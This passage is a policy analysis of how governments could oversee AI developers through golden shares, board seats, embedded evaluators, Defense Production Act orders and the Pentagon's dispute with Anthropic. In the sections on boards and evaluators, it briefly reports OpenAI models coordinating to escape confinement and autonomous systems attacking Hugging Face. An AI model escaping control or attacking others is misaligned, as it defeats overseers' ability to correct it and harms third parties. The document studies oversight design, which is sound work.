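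The definition of a covered model matters as much as the vetoes. Developers update their models often, and requiring consent for every update would delay urgent repairs. A charter could exempt updates that only tighten safeguards, but someone would have to check that an update did only that. The developer would also run most of the tests that show whether a model is covered, so it could avoid the veto by testing badly.

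The charter must also set out what happens if the agency does not answer. Treating silence as refusal could let an overworked agency hold up safe models for months, while treating it as consent would let dangerous ones through. A compromise would be to let the developer proceed after 30 days unless the agency objects and gives reasons, with the 30 days starting only once the agency has complete test results and access to the model.

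Investors would probably object to golden shares. Bauerle Danzman argues that they reduce a company's value to its other owners and would raise financing costs if they became common. Frontier developers need a great deal of capital, so they might accept golden shares only if their competitors had to do the same.

Suppose that the developer in the imagined venture had such a charter when it planned to release its dangerous model in ten days.

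The golden share does well on STOP if the developer obeys. The release would need the government's consent, which officials could withhold without proving that the directors had breached a duty. If the developer refused to wait, the government could ask a court for an urgent order. An order that came after the release could still help if customers reach the model only through the developer's servers, because the developer could withdraw the model. Once the developer has published the weights, however, a clause declaring the release void will not retrieve the copies.

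On CHANGE, a golden share with a fifth veto would let the government forbid the developer to loosen a safeguard, but not order it to build a better one. The government could refuse to approve the next model until the developer repaired the current one, but this would work only if the developer badly wanted to release the next model. A charter could borrow the US Steel wording and forbid the developer to "fail to follow" an agency's safety recommendations, but the agency would then need to recognise a poor repair.

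The veto over dissolving the safety team has the same weakness. OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. In May 2024 its two leaders resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get computing power. A veto could have prevented the disbanding but not the resignations, and without a guaranteed minimum computing budget, the shortage could have continued.

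On SEE, a golden share by itself gives officials only the information the company includes in its request for consent. The charter can require more, such as test results and access for outside evaluators, but a contract could do the same. The greater problem is that a developer might never ask for consent. Lutnick could learn about Granite City because the company had told 800 workers. A developer that began to use a dangerous model internally might tell only a few dozen people, all bound to secrecy.

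On RUN, the charter could forbid the developer from switching off a model that hospitals depend on, much as US Steel's forbids plant closures. That would restrain a solvent company that wanted to save money, but it would not cover a bankrupt company's electricity bill. Nor would it let officials take over, any more than an ordinary share would.

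## Government-appointed directors and board observers

A board seat might let a government learn of a plan that a developer would never submit for consent under a golden share, and argue against it before managers commit to it. This would work only if the managers brought the plan to the board and the director were free to tell the government about it.

### What directors may do and whom they serve

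Directors exercise power as a group, usually by majority vote, so one government appointee on a board of nine can question managers, vote and record a dissent, but cannot give employees orders. A director's strongest individual right is to information. In Delaware, directors may examine the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to their position, and a company that refuses must prove that the purpose is improper.

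Directors owe the company and its shareholders a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before deciding, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the company's interests above their own and those of whoever appointed them. A government appointee at an ordinary company breaches the duty of loyalty by voting to delay a profitable product only because the administration wants a delay. The appointee may still vote for delay because the product could bring lawsuits or ruin the company's reputation. A dangerous AI model often carries these risks, so the duty of loyalty restricts the appointee most when the harm would fall on people who cannot make the company pay for it.

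Public benefit corporations let their directors consider interests besides shareholders' profits, and OpenAI goes furthest. In October 2025 it promised the attorneys general of Delaware and California that its directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. A public appointee to its board would have the same freedom as every other director to put safety ahead of profit.

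The duty of loyalty also requires directors to keep company information confidential, so a director cannot pass board papers to an agency unless the company agrees or the law requires it. Delaware courts have sometimes let an investor see what its director sees, where everyone understood that the director represented that investor, but a government would be wise to put that access in a written agreement. US conflict-of-interest law treats a company's financial interests as belonging to any serving official on its board, so an AI regulator who joined a developer's board would generally need a waiver to keep regulating that developer.

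### Observers

Board observers have no vote and normally owe the company only the duties in their contract, so they can openly serve the agency that sent them. In *Obasi Investment v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals* (2019), a federal appeals court held that investors could not sue two observers as if they were directors, partly because the observers could not vote.

The contract that grants an observer seat usually lets the company exclude the observer when the board discusses trade secrets, conflicts of interest or legal advice. Legal advice is the hardest exception to negotiate away, because a company that shares its lawyers' advice with an outsider may lose the right to keep it from opponents in court. A board worried about a dangerous model would probably want its lawyers present, so the observer could miss the most important discussion.

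### Three presidential directors at Comsat

Congress created Comsat, a privately owned satellite company, through the Communications Satellite Act of 1962. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors, with the Senate's consent, for three-year terms. Telephone and telegraph companies at first elected six directors, and the other shareholders elected six. President Johnson's first choices were the chairman of General Motors, the head of the AFL-CIO labour federation and the president of the University of California.

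Comsat's three presidential directors could not outvote the other twelve, but they could decide a dispute between the two blocks of six. The Act gave them no veto and no separate duty to the public. The government had stronger powers over Comsat outside the board. The Federal Communications Commission regulated its rates and approved its later share issues, and the State Department advised it on foreign negotiations. It is hard to identify a major decision that the presidential directors changed. The arrangement lasted until about 2000, when Lockheed Martin bought the company.

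### Treasury directors in rescued banks

The bank rescue of 2008 offers better evidence, because the government could appoint directors at some banks but not others. Under the Capital Purchase Program, the US Treasury invested about $205 billion in 707 banks, mostly through preferred shares that paid a fixed dividend and normally carried no vote. The Treasury could ask a bank's permission to send an observer after five missed quarterly dividends, and could elect two directors after six.

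The programme's drawback was that banks that expect cheap public capital in a crisis have less reason to hold enough of their own (Pezone, 2023, *The Carrot and the Stick*). In the full study, also titled *The Carrot and the Stick*, Mücke, Pelizzon and colleagues (2024), including Pezone, used the number of payments each bank had missed to test whether the threat of Treasury directors counteracted this. If banks skipped dividends only when they ran out of cash, there should have been no sharp break between five and six missed payments. The study found a sharp break at five, which suggests that banks took care to stop just short of the threshold.

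The missed payments did not have to be consecutive, so a bank that had missed five had to make every later payment to keep the Treasury's appointees off its board. For a bank that had received $25 million, this cost $312,500 a quarter while the dividend rate was 5 percent. Some banks evidently thought that was worth paying, but the result doesn't show whether they would have given up a profitable line of business for the same purpose.

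The evidence about what the directors did once appointed is weaker. Mücke and colleagues report that appointments were "associated with" better bank performance and lower pay for chief executives. *The carrot and the stick*, an earlier draft, said that appointments "led to" both, and to higher stock market valuations. The later wording is safer because the Treasury chose which boards to join, and some banks that had missed six payments would have recovered anyway.

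A government would find it harder to use the same threat against an AI developer. A bank cannot plausibly deny missing a dividend, but safety failures are harder to count, and the developer usually does the counting. Suppose a contract let the government appoint directors after six serious safety incidents. A developer that had recorded five could avoid the appointments either by improving safety or by classifying the next incident as minor.

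The Treasury's interests were also close to those of other investors, who generally wanted a sound bank that could pay its dividends. A safety director at an AI company, by contrast, might want a delay that costs shareholders billions. The Treasury's right to appoint directors was also slow to take effect, because it required six missed quarterly payments, and at least 15 months passed between the first and the sixth. The Treasury first used the right in July 2011, at First Banks of St. Louis and Royal Bancshares of Pennsylvania, almost three years after the programme began.

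### The US Steel director

The national security agreement for US Steel lets the president appoint an independent director even if the company has not breached the agreement, according to PublicSource. National security lawyers quoted by The Sun Malaysia said that federal agencies often require a say over who joins a board after a foreign takeover, but that a director beholden to the president seemed new.

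An earlier version of the deal would have given the directors more power. In September 2024, Nippon Steel proposed that US Steel be barred from cutting production capacity without the consent of a majority of three independent American directors, each approved by the federal committee reviewing the takeover. Any two of them could have blocked a cut, even if the rest of the board supported it. The final agreement instead gave the main vetoes to the president and added one presidential appointee to the board.

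The vetoes proposed in 2024 would have belonged to people who owed duties to US Steel, while the president owes it none. The director Trump appointed is in a more awkward position, because Delaware courts have held that the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary should manage it for the benefit of its parent, which here is Nippon Steel. The unpublished security agreement may change this duty or let the director report to the government. There is no public record of the director changing a decision, and the Granite City dispute ended before Trump filled the seat.

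### When directors make a company part of the state

A government that wants more than one director could ask for a majority of the board, but the company may then be bound by the Constitution. The artist Michael Lebron rented a billboard in New York's Pennsylvania Station for a work attacking the politics of the Coors brewing family. Amtrak, the passenger railway that controlled the space, rejected the work as political. Lebron sued under the First Amendment, which restricts governments but not private companies. The law that created Amtrak said it was not a government agency.

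In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court held 8–1 that a corporation is part of the government for First Amendment purposes, regardless of how Congress labels it, if the government creates it by special law to pursue governmental objectives and keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. Amtrak met all three conditions. Lebron still lost, because an appeals court later found that Amtrak's ban on political advertising at the site in dispute was lawful.

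Comsat would have failed the test, since the president named only a fifth of its board. The Court distinguished Amtrak from the freight railway Conrail, where the government had named most of the directors only until the railway repaid its government loans. A bankrupt data centre whose board was temporarily controlled by a government lender would look more like Conrail.

A national AI laboratory that Congress set up, with most of its directors appointed by the president, could well meet the test. If courts then applied the rest of the Bill of Rights, the laboratory's scans of users' conversations for signs of weapon-making might count as government searches, which the Fourth Amendment limits. Users might also challenge a model's refusal to discuss certain political views, though the government could reply that the model's answers were its own speech. The board would have full authority over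 safeguards but less legal freedom than a private company to design them.

Senator Sanders's proposal for public half-ownership of existing AI companies is a harder case. The public fund might win most of the board seats, but Congress would not have created the companies, so they would not meet the first condition in *Lebron*.

### What reaches the board of an AI developer

Helen Toner, a director of OpenAI when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, later said that the board had learned of the launch from Twitter. Managers had regarded it as a small research preview, but it turned out to be one of the most important launches in the industry's history. A government appointee on that board would have learned of it when the public did.

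Developers have since written procedures for release decisions, but these still rely mostly on managers. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group advises company leaders, who make the decision, and a committee of directors oversees the process. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy left the decision to the chief executive and a designated safety officer, but required them to share it with the board before going ahead.

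Decisions during training and internal use are even less likely to reach a board. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, examined an incident in which OpenAI's models coordinated to escape their confinement. By its account, employees decided how to test a model of unknown ability, whether to supervise it, what to do when they discovered the escape attempt and how soon to resume. Directors can vote on such choices in advance only if the board has told staff which ones to bring to it.

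Under the 2025 commitments, the chair of the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee may attend the for-profit company's board meetings as an observer and receive its safety papers. The committee can require safety measures and halt a release. Microsoft also had an observer on OpenAI's board, but one with no such powers to draw on. It took the non-voting seat after the leadership crisis of November 2023 and gave it up in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the two companies' relationship.

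That crisis also showed the limits of a board majority's power. The directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days.

How much a director learns depends heavily on what managers put in the board papers. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research much faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just under two and it thought exceeding two was plausible. Directors who saw only a summary like the public one would not have known how close the estimate was to two. They could demand the underlying data, but they would need to know what to ask for and how to read it.

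Suppose the government had appointed one of nine directors at the developer in the imagined venture. Ten days before the release, the director's best chance is on SEE. The director could demand the hacking tests, but might not understand them or be free to share them with an agency. On STOP and CHANGE, the director would have to bring the matter to the board and persuade at least four colleagues. On RUN, a single director has no authority over the machines.

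### Evaluators inside the companies

Directors lack time and technical knowledge, which outside evaluators now working inside the companies can supply. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only a finished model, shortly before release, is too late. Its main example, the attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on the AI company Hugging Face, arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which outsiders cannot test by sending questions to a model.

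In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto METR's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). METR had accepted weaker terms for an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). That review was based only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have blocked its publication, though it made no redactions.

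METR's first long assessment shows what evaluators can learn with inside access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and drew on about fifteen interviews and internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. Few directors could spend that long on one question. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

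The public saw the conclusions but little of the evidence behind them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose this and describe the important redactions.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. In September, Altman also promised evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise describes "scoped rules of access". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds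 Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise.

| Evaluator | What it can examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, data and staff | Anthropic can redact the evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, training records and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
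| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems, with six people for four months | OpenAI must confirm what staff say before Apollo can publish it, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models, their raw reasoning and selected alignment tests, for six weeks | It cannot publish results about models used only internally |
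| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

The evaluators' access to staff is particularly weak. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion with an employee the company has not approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

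The companies granted all of this access by agreement, so none of it is a government control right. OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets any more. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which can act on them, but the agreement does not provide for sharing them with any public agency. In the imagined venture, an evaluator embedded at the developer would probably understand the hacking tests better than any director, but might have to keep quiet about them until after the release.

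A government could close that gap without a board seat by providing money or land only if the company gives evaluators access and an agency receives their unredacted reports within a day or two. Legislation could go further, as it does for resident inspectors at nuclear plants. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

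## Defense Production Act orders and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Production Act already lets the president give some orders to AI developers, even if the government has no shares in them, no seat on their boards and no existing contract with them. Congress passed the act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, to get weapons and materials produced, so it is much better suited to making a developer supply a model than to making the developer withhold one.

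### The powers that remain

The Act originally had seven titles. Congress let four expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The expired titles included the power to requisition property, which would have come close to a takeover right. Titles I, III and VII survive.

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to fill defence orders before its other orders, to accept a contract it doesn't want, and to follow the president's allocation of materials, services and facilities. Agencies routinely use the power to put defence orders first. They have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, according to research by the former military appeals judge James Baker that Rozenshtein (2026) cites in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*.

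Title III provides money. In October 2026, for example, the Department of Energy announced up to $150 million of Title III funding for oil refineries. The government could help pay for a data centre's power plant in the same way and attach conditions, but the company could decline the money.

Title VII contains several unrelated powers, including section 721, the basis for the US Steel golden share. It also lets the government demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. President Biden used this power in October 2023 to order developers to report on their training of very large models, their safety test results and their protection of the weights. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its rules for regular reporting.

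Biden's order came closer to passing the SEE test than any other use of the Act. Under Title VII, the government could demand information from the developer in the imagined venture even though the developer has no contract with either agency. But the power works best on information that already exists. If the developer had never tested whether its model could break into computer networks, officials would have no results to collect, and a court might not let them order new tests.

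### In force until December 11

Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. In December 2025, Congress moved the expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap funding law moved it again, to December 11 (bill text, Congressional Record, 2026). GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the president signed that law in early September. The Act is still in force, but most of it will lapse within days unless Congress acts again.

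Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times, by Taxpayers for Common Sense's count, but it let the powers lapse from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts or add priority ratings to existing ones, but they can arguably still place orders under contracts that already have a rating, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. A few provisions, including section 721, never expire.

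A House bill would extend the Act to September 2031 but narrow Title I. It would let the president use the priority power only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but by mid-August the Senate had no matching bill. The new limit might not restrain a determined president much, because presidents declare national emergencies often and on broad grounds, but it would make Title I harder to use in an ordinary dispute over contract terms.

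### How a priority order works

Commerce Department regulations (15 CFR part 700) set out how priority orders, known as "rated orders", work. The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 a year, mostly for ordinary military supplies. A valid order must carry a priority rating, a delivery date, an authorised signature and a statement that it is a rated order.

The usual rating is DO. The higher rating, DX, is reserved for a few programmes that the secretary or deputy secretary of defense has approved. Contractors must pass the rating on to their suppliers, so a rated order for a missile also gives priority to the orders for its electronics.

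| Type of order | Comes before | Supplier's deadline to accept or reject |
|---|---|---|
| DO | Unrated orders | 15 working days |
| DX | DO and unrated orders | 10 working days |
| Emergency preparedness order, rated DO or DX | The same orders as its rating | As little as 6 hours after a disaster, or 12 hours when one is imminent |

A supplier must normally accept a rated order and may not charge more than it charges other customers for a comparable order. If it cannot meet the delivery date, it must reject the order and offer the earliest date it can meet. It may also refuse in a few other cases, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Three of these matter for AI:

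- The buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment.
- The supplier does not provide the item or service.
- The supplier makes the item only for its own use and has sold none in the past two years.

The own-use exception could shield a developer's most dangerous models from rated orders. A developer plainly supplies the models it sells to businesses, but it does not supply a stronger model that only its own staff use. It could therefore reject a rated order for the stronger model unless Commerce intervened.

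A company that wilfully disobeys an order commits a crime, punishable under the Act by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the prospect of prison might matter to its executives. The government can also ask a court to order compliance. The Act also encourages compliance by shielding companies from liability to other customers whose orders they delay as a result.

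### First place in the queue for computing power

The easiest use of Title I on an AI company would be to buy what the company already sells, with priority over other customers. Rozenshtein treats this power as well established for software and IT services. If the Pentagon needed to use a model during a crisis and the developer's servers were full, a rated order would put the Pentagon ahead of the developer's other customers. A rated order to a cloud operator could give the Pentagon the same priority for computing time.

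This power could also help the government with RUN, by keeping supplies flowing to a failing operator. In January 2001, during California's electricity crisis, the Clinton administration used the Act to make natural gas suppliers keep selling to the utility Pacific Gas and Electric, which they feared could not pay them. The Bush administration extended the order into February. The order kept gas flowing to the utility's customers before the company went bankrupt in April.

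A government could protect a struggling data centre in a similar way, by requiring suppliers of electricity, spare parts or maintenance to serve it first. Someone would still have to pay for the supplies and run the building. The priority power doesn't let officials take over the operator's job, and a rated order for engineers' services cannot stop them from resigning.

### Supply without the developer's limits

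A demand for a model without the developer's usage limits is much harder to judge. Developers usually sell access under a policy that forbids certain uses. The government might want the same model and weights without some of the contract's prohibitions. Rozenshtein thinks the legal answer depends mainly on whether a court sees this as an existing product on new terms or as a new product.

The government would argue that striking out a clause does not change the product. It could rely on the priority power, or on the allocation power, which lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary. If the developer invoked its regular terms of sale to refuse an order, the Commerce Department could direct it to accept the order anyway.

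The developer would answer that its limits are part of the service. If it sells the model only with those limits, an unrestricted version is a service it does not supply. The equal-treatment rule also helps the developer, because it entitles the government to the same terms as other customers, and those terms include the usage policy. A developer that has already relaxed its policy for some military customers would find this harder to argue, because it has shown that its terms are negotiable.

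The lawyer Charlie Bullock, whom Rozenshtein quotes, thinks neither side is certain to win. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power somewhat favors the government. But there is hardly any modern case law on that power, and no court has decided whether it can override an AI company's usage policy.

### Forced retraining

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, so a model may refuse a use that the customer's contract permits. The government might order the developer to retrain the model to remove these refusals, which is the hardest demand to defend.

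A retrained model looks much more like a new product. Federal agencies have sometimes argued that the Act lets the government force companies to make things they don't ordinarily supply. Baker disagrees, arguing that Congress would have had to grant that power clearly. The government's best reply is that the Act defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item, which could cover retraining a model.

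Under the major questions doctrine, courts doubt that Congress meant to give the executive branch vast powers through vague wording. Shortly before Rozenshtein wrote, the Supreme Court used the doctrine to strike down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs. The Defense Production Act is a stronger basis for broad executive power than most statutes, since Congress plainly intended to let presidents direct parts of the economy. But an order to rebuild a product is much further from that intention than an order to deliver one early.

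The FBI's dispute with Apple is the closest precedent. In 2015 and 2016, the FBI asked courts to make Apple write software to help unlock iPhones. It relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers. A magistrate judge in New York refused, reasoning that Congress had chosen not to give the government this power. In the best-known case, over a phone used by one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California, the FBI found another way to unlock the phone before the courts settled the matter.

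The government would have a stronger legal case against an AI developer under the Defense Production Act, which expressly allows compulsion, than it had against Apple under the All Writs Act, which does not. But the Apple cases suggest that judges may hesitate to make a company build something that defeats the purpose of its own product.

A developer could also argue that training a model involves editorial choices, so an order to remove safeguards would violate the First Amendment by forcing the developer to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some of the ways platforms select and arrange content are protected expression. Several justices questioned how far this protection extends to algorithms, and scholars disagree about whether it covers AI training.

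Even if the government won in court, it might not get the model it wanted. The developer's engineers would do the retraining, and officials would have trouble telling whether poor results came from the difficulty of the work or from a lack of effort. The government could try to demand the weights and do the work itself, but a developer that has never sold its weights could say it does not supply them. It could add that Congress let the power to requisition property expire in 1953.

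### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It had relaxed its terms for national security work but still prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon accepted these terms at first.

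In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days. On February 24, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until February 27 to accept the new terms. Hegseth said that if it refused, the government could use the Defense Production Act to make it supply the technology. Officials also threatened to label the company a supply chain risk.

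The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and military commanders should decide how to use lawful tools. Surveillance law and the department's own policy on autonomous weapons already set limits, and the department did not want to negotiate with a supplier over a disputed use during an operation. Anthropic held that current models were not reliable enough for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. It also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI, which can combine scattered data, much of it legally bought, into a detailed picture of a person's life.

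Anthropic refused on February 26. Amodei said the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential to national defence. Rozenshtein made the same point.

The deadline passed without an order under the Act. Instead, on February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would exclude the company. On March 3, Hegseth formally found that using Claude in the department's systems posed a "significant supply chain risk", and Anthropic received notice by email the next day. On March 6, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

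By designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, the Pentagon also barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. A customer can normally withdraw only its own business, but the designation made some of Anthropic's sales to other companies depend on the dispute.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws, and actions under each are challenged in a different court. The government told the courts that the company might disable or alter its models during a military operation if Anthropic objected to how the military was using them. Anthropic replied that it could not change or switch off a model already running on the government's systems.

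In March, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures before her. In August, she found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

The appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite conclusion on September 25, voting two to one to uphold the exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judges Katsas and Rao held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk that the statute covers, while Judge Henderson dissented.

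The two rulings concern different laws, so both can stand. The law in the San Francisco case defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the 2018 law refers to "any person". An American company with a declared policy fits the second definition more easily than the first.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. The company also argues that the Pentagon denied it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

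On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would take the case. The court had apparently not yet decided whether to do so. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favourable to the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, but the split vote and the conflicting decision in California also make a rehearing more likely.

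If the ruling stands, an agency that dislikes a supplier's conditions may be able to treat them as a security risk. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that American companies would face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The Pentagon's supporters would answer that no company has a right to a defence contract, and that the military must be able to remove software it doesn't trust.

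### Terms for every agency

In March 2026, the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchasing agreements that many federal agencies use, proposed an AI clause that would have extended the Pentagon's approach to civilian agencies. The clause would have required contractors to license their AI systems for any lawful government purpose and prohibited those systems from refusing to answer because of the contractor's discretionary policies.

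The rule on refusals goes further than "any lawful use". A company can easily delete a clause from its usage policy, but its model may still refuse requests because of how the company trained it. To comply fully, a developer might have to build a special version for the government, which is close to the forced retraining that would be hard to defend under the Defense Production Act.

The same demand avoids most of the legal difficulty when it is a contract term, because a company that signs has agreed to it and one that objects can decline the work. Purchasing terms therefore give the government real power over CHANGE at companies that need government customers. These terms directly cover only what the government buys, so a developer could keep its ordinary safeguards on the version it sells to everyone else.

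The Pentagon used its purchasing power to remove a supplier's limits, but agencies can use the same legal mechanism to tighten safeguards. For example, an agency could refuse to buy from any developer that releases a model before outside evaluators have tested it for dangerous abilities.

### Whether the threat worked

Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone made companies give in. Baker has argued that the government can negotiate results using a power it only might have, as it apparently did with the golden share at Granite City.

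Little evidence suggests that the threat to use the Defense Production Act had the same effect. Anthropic, the only company Hegseth is known to have threatened with it, refused within two days. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work before the February threat, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too, so the threat cannot explain those decisions.

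OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work on the night of February 27. The timing is consistent with government pressure, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to sign, because the Pentagon had just expelled its competitor Anthropic. OpenAI said its contract allowed all lawful uses but excluded using its models for domestic mass surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons independently. If so, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI similar to those it had rejected from Anthropic, though the companies may have differed on the wording and who would enforce it.

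US Steel had already accepted the government's veto and could easily keep its plant supplied. Anthropic, by contrast, would have been giving up limits it had defended in public, under a law that might not have required it to. Most of its business also came from customers other than the Pentagon. Bullock expected that if the government issued an order, the company would comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order, which can sometimes happen within days.

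Exclusion was easier for the government to use because it did not require Anthropic's cooperation. But it could not give the Pentagon what it wanted, which was Claude without the limits, and the department ended up ordering its staff to stop using Claude. The threat of exclusion would be far more serious for a company that depends on public land, loans and contracts than it was for Anthropic.

### Whether the Act can stop a release

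Officials with ten days to stop the imagined developer's release would want less use of a model, whereas the government wanted more in its dispute with Anthropic. Title I of the Defense Production Act does not expressly let the government ban a product because it is dangerous, but officials could try to use the title in two ways.

An agency could block the release of a new model by placing rated orders under the Defense Production Act for so much of a data centre's computing capacity that too little remained to serve the model. The government would have to pay for that capacity and show a defence need for it. It would also have to place orders at every other data centre where the developer could run the model. Even under the top-priority DX rating, the ordinary deadline would give the supplier ten working days to reply, so its answer might not arrive until after the release.

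The allocation power fits better because the Commerce Department's regulations allow directives that order a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or to use its facilities for something else. The US government has used allocation to hold goods back before. During the Korean War, it rationed aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Act to stop companies from exporting certain masks and gloves without its approval.

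In both cases, officials held goods back from some buyers because others needed them more. The imagined developer's model isn't scarce in that sense, since the developer can copy it at almost no cost. The government could answer that it was directing scarce computing power away from a harmful use. It could also point out that the Act defines national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure, which a model able to break into well-defended networks might threaten.

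A court might well regard this as safety regulation under another name and apply the major questions doctrine. To control distribution in the civilian market, the government would also have to find that the material was scarce and essential to national defence. When the government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it used export controls rather than the Defense Production Act.

An order that eventually failed in court could still delay the model's release. The emergency rules can require a developer to reply to a rated order within hours, and a developer that obeyed an allocation directive while challenging it would lose at least a few days. Officials might use that time to test the model or negotiate a limited launch.

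## March-in rights and government data rights

March-in rights and data rights exist only where public money has helped to pay for an invention, software or technical records, whereas the Defense Production Act can apply to a company that has never taken public money. A march-in right lets a funding agency make the owner of a publicly funded invention license it to others. Data rights let the government use, copy or share technical data and software from its contracts. Both address the risk that a company will keep to itself something the public helped to pay for, but with a dangerous AI model, officials usually worry that it will spread.

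### The Bayh-Dole bargain

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities, other nonprofits and small businesses keep the patents on inventions they make with federal money. The rules in NIH's *Bayh-Dole Regulations* cover companies of any size, so a frontier developer with a federal research contract would normally own its inventions too. The Department of Energy is a partial exception, because older laws give it ownership of large companies' inventions unless it waives the right.

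According to the law firm WSGR, the Act covers inventions that the recipient conceived or first got to work under a federal funding agreement. If a developer had a training method working before signing the agreement, the government gets no rights to it.

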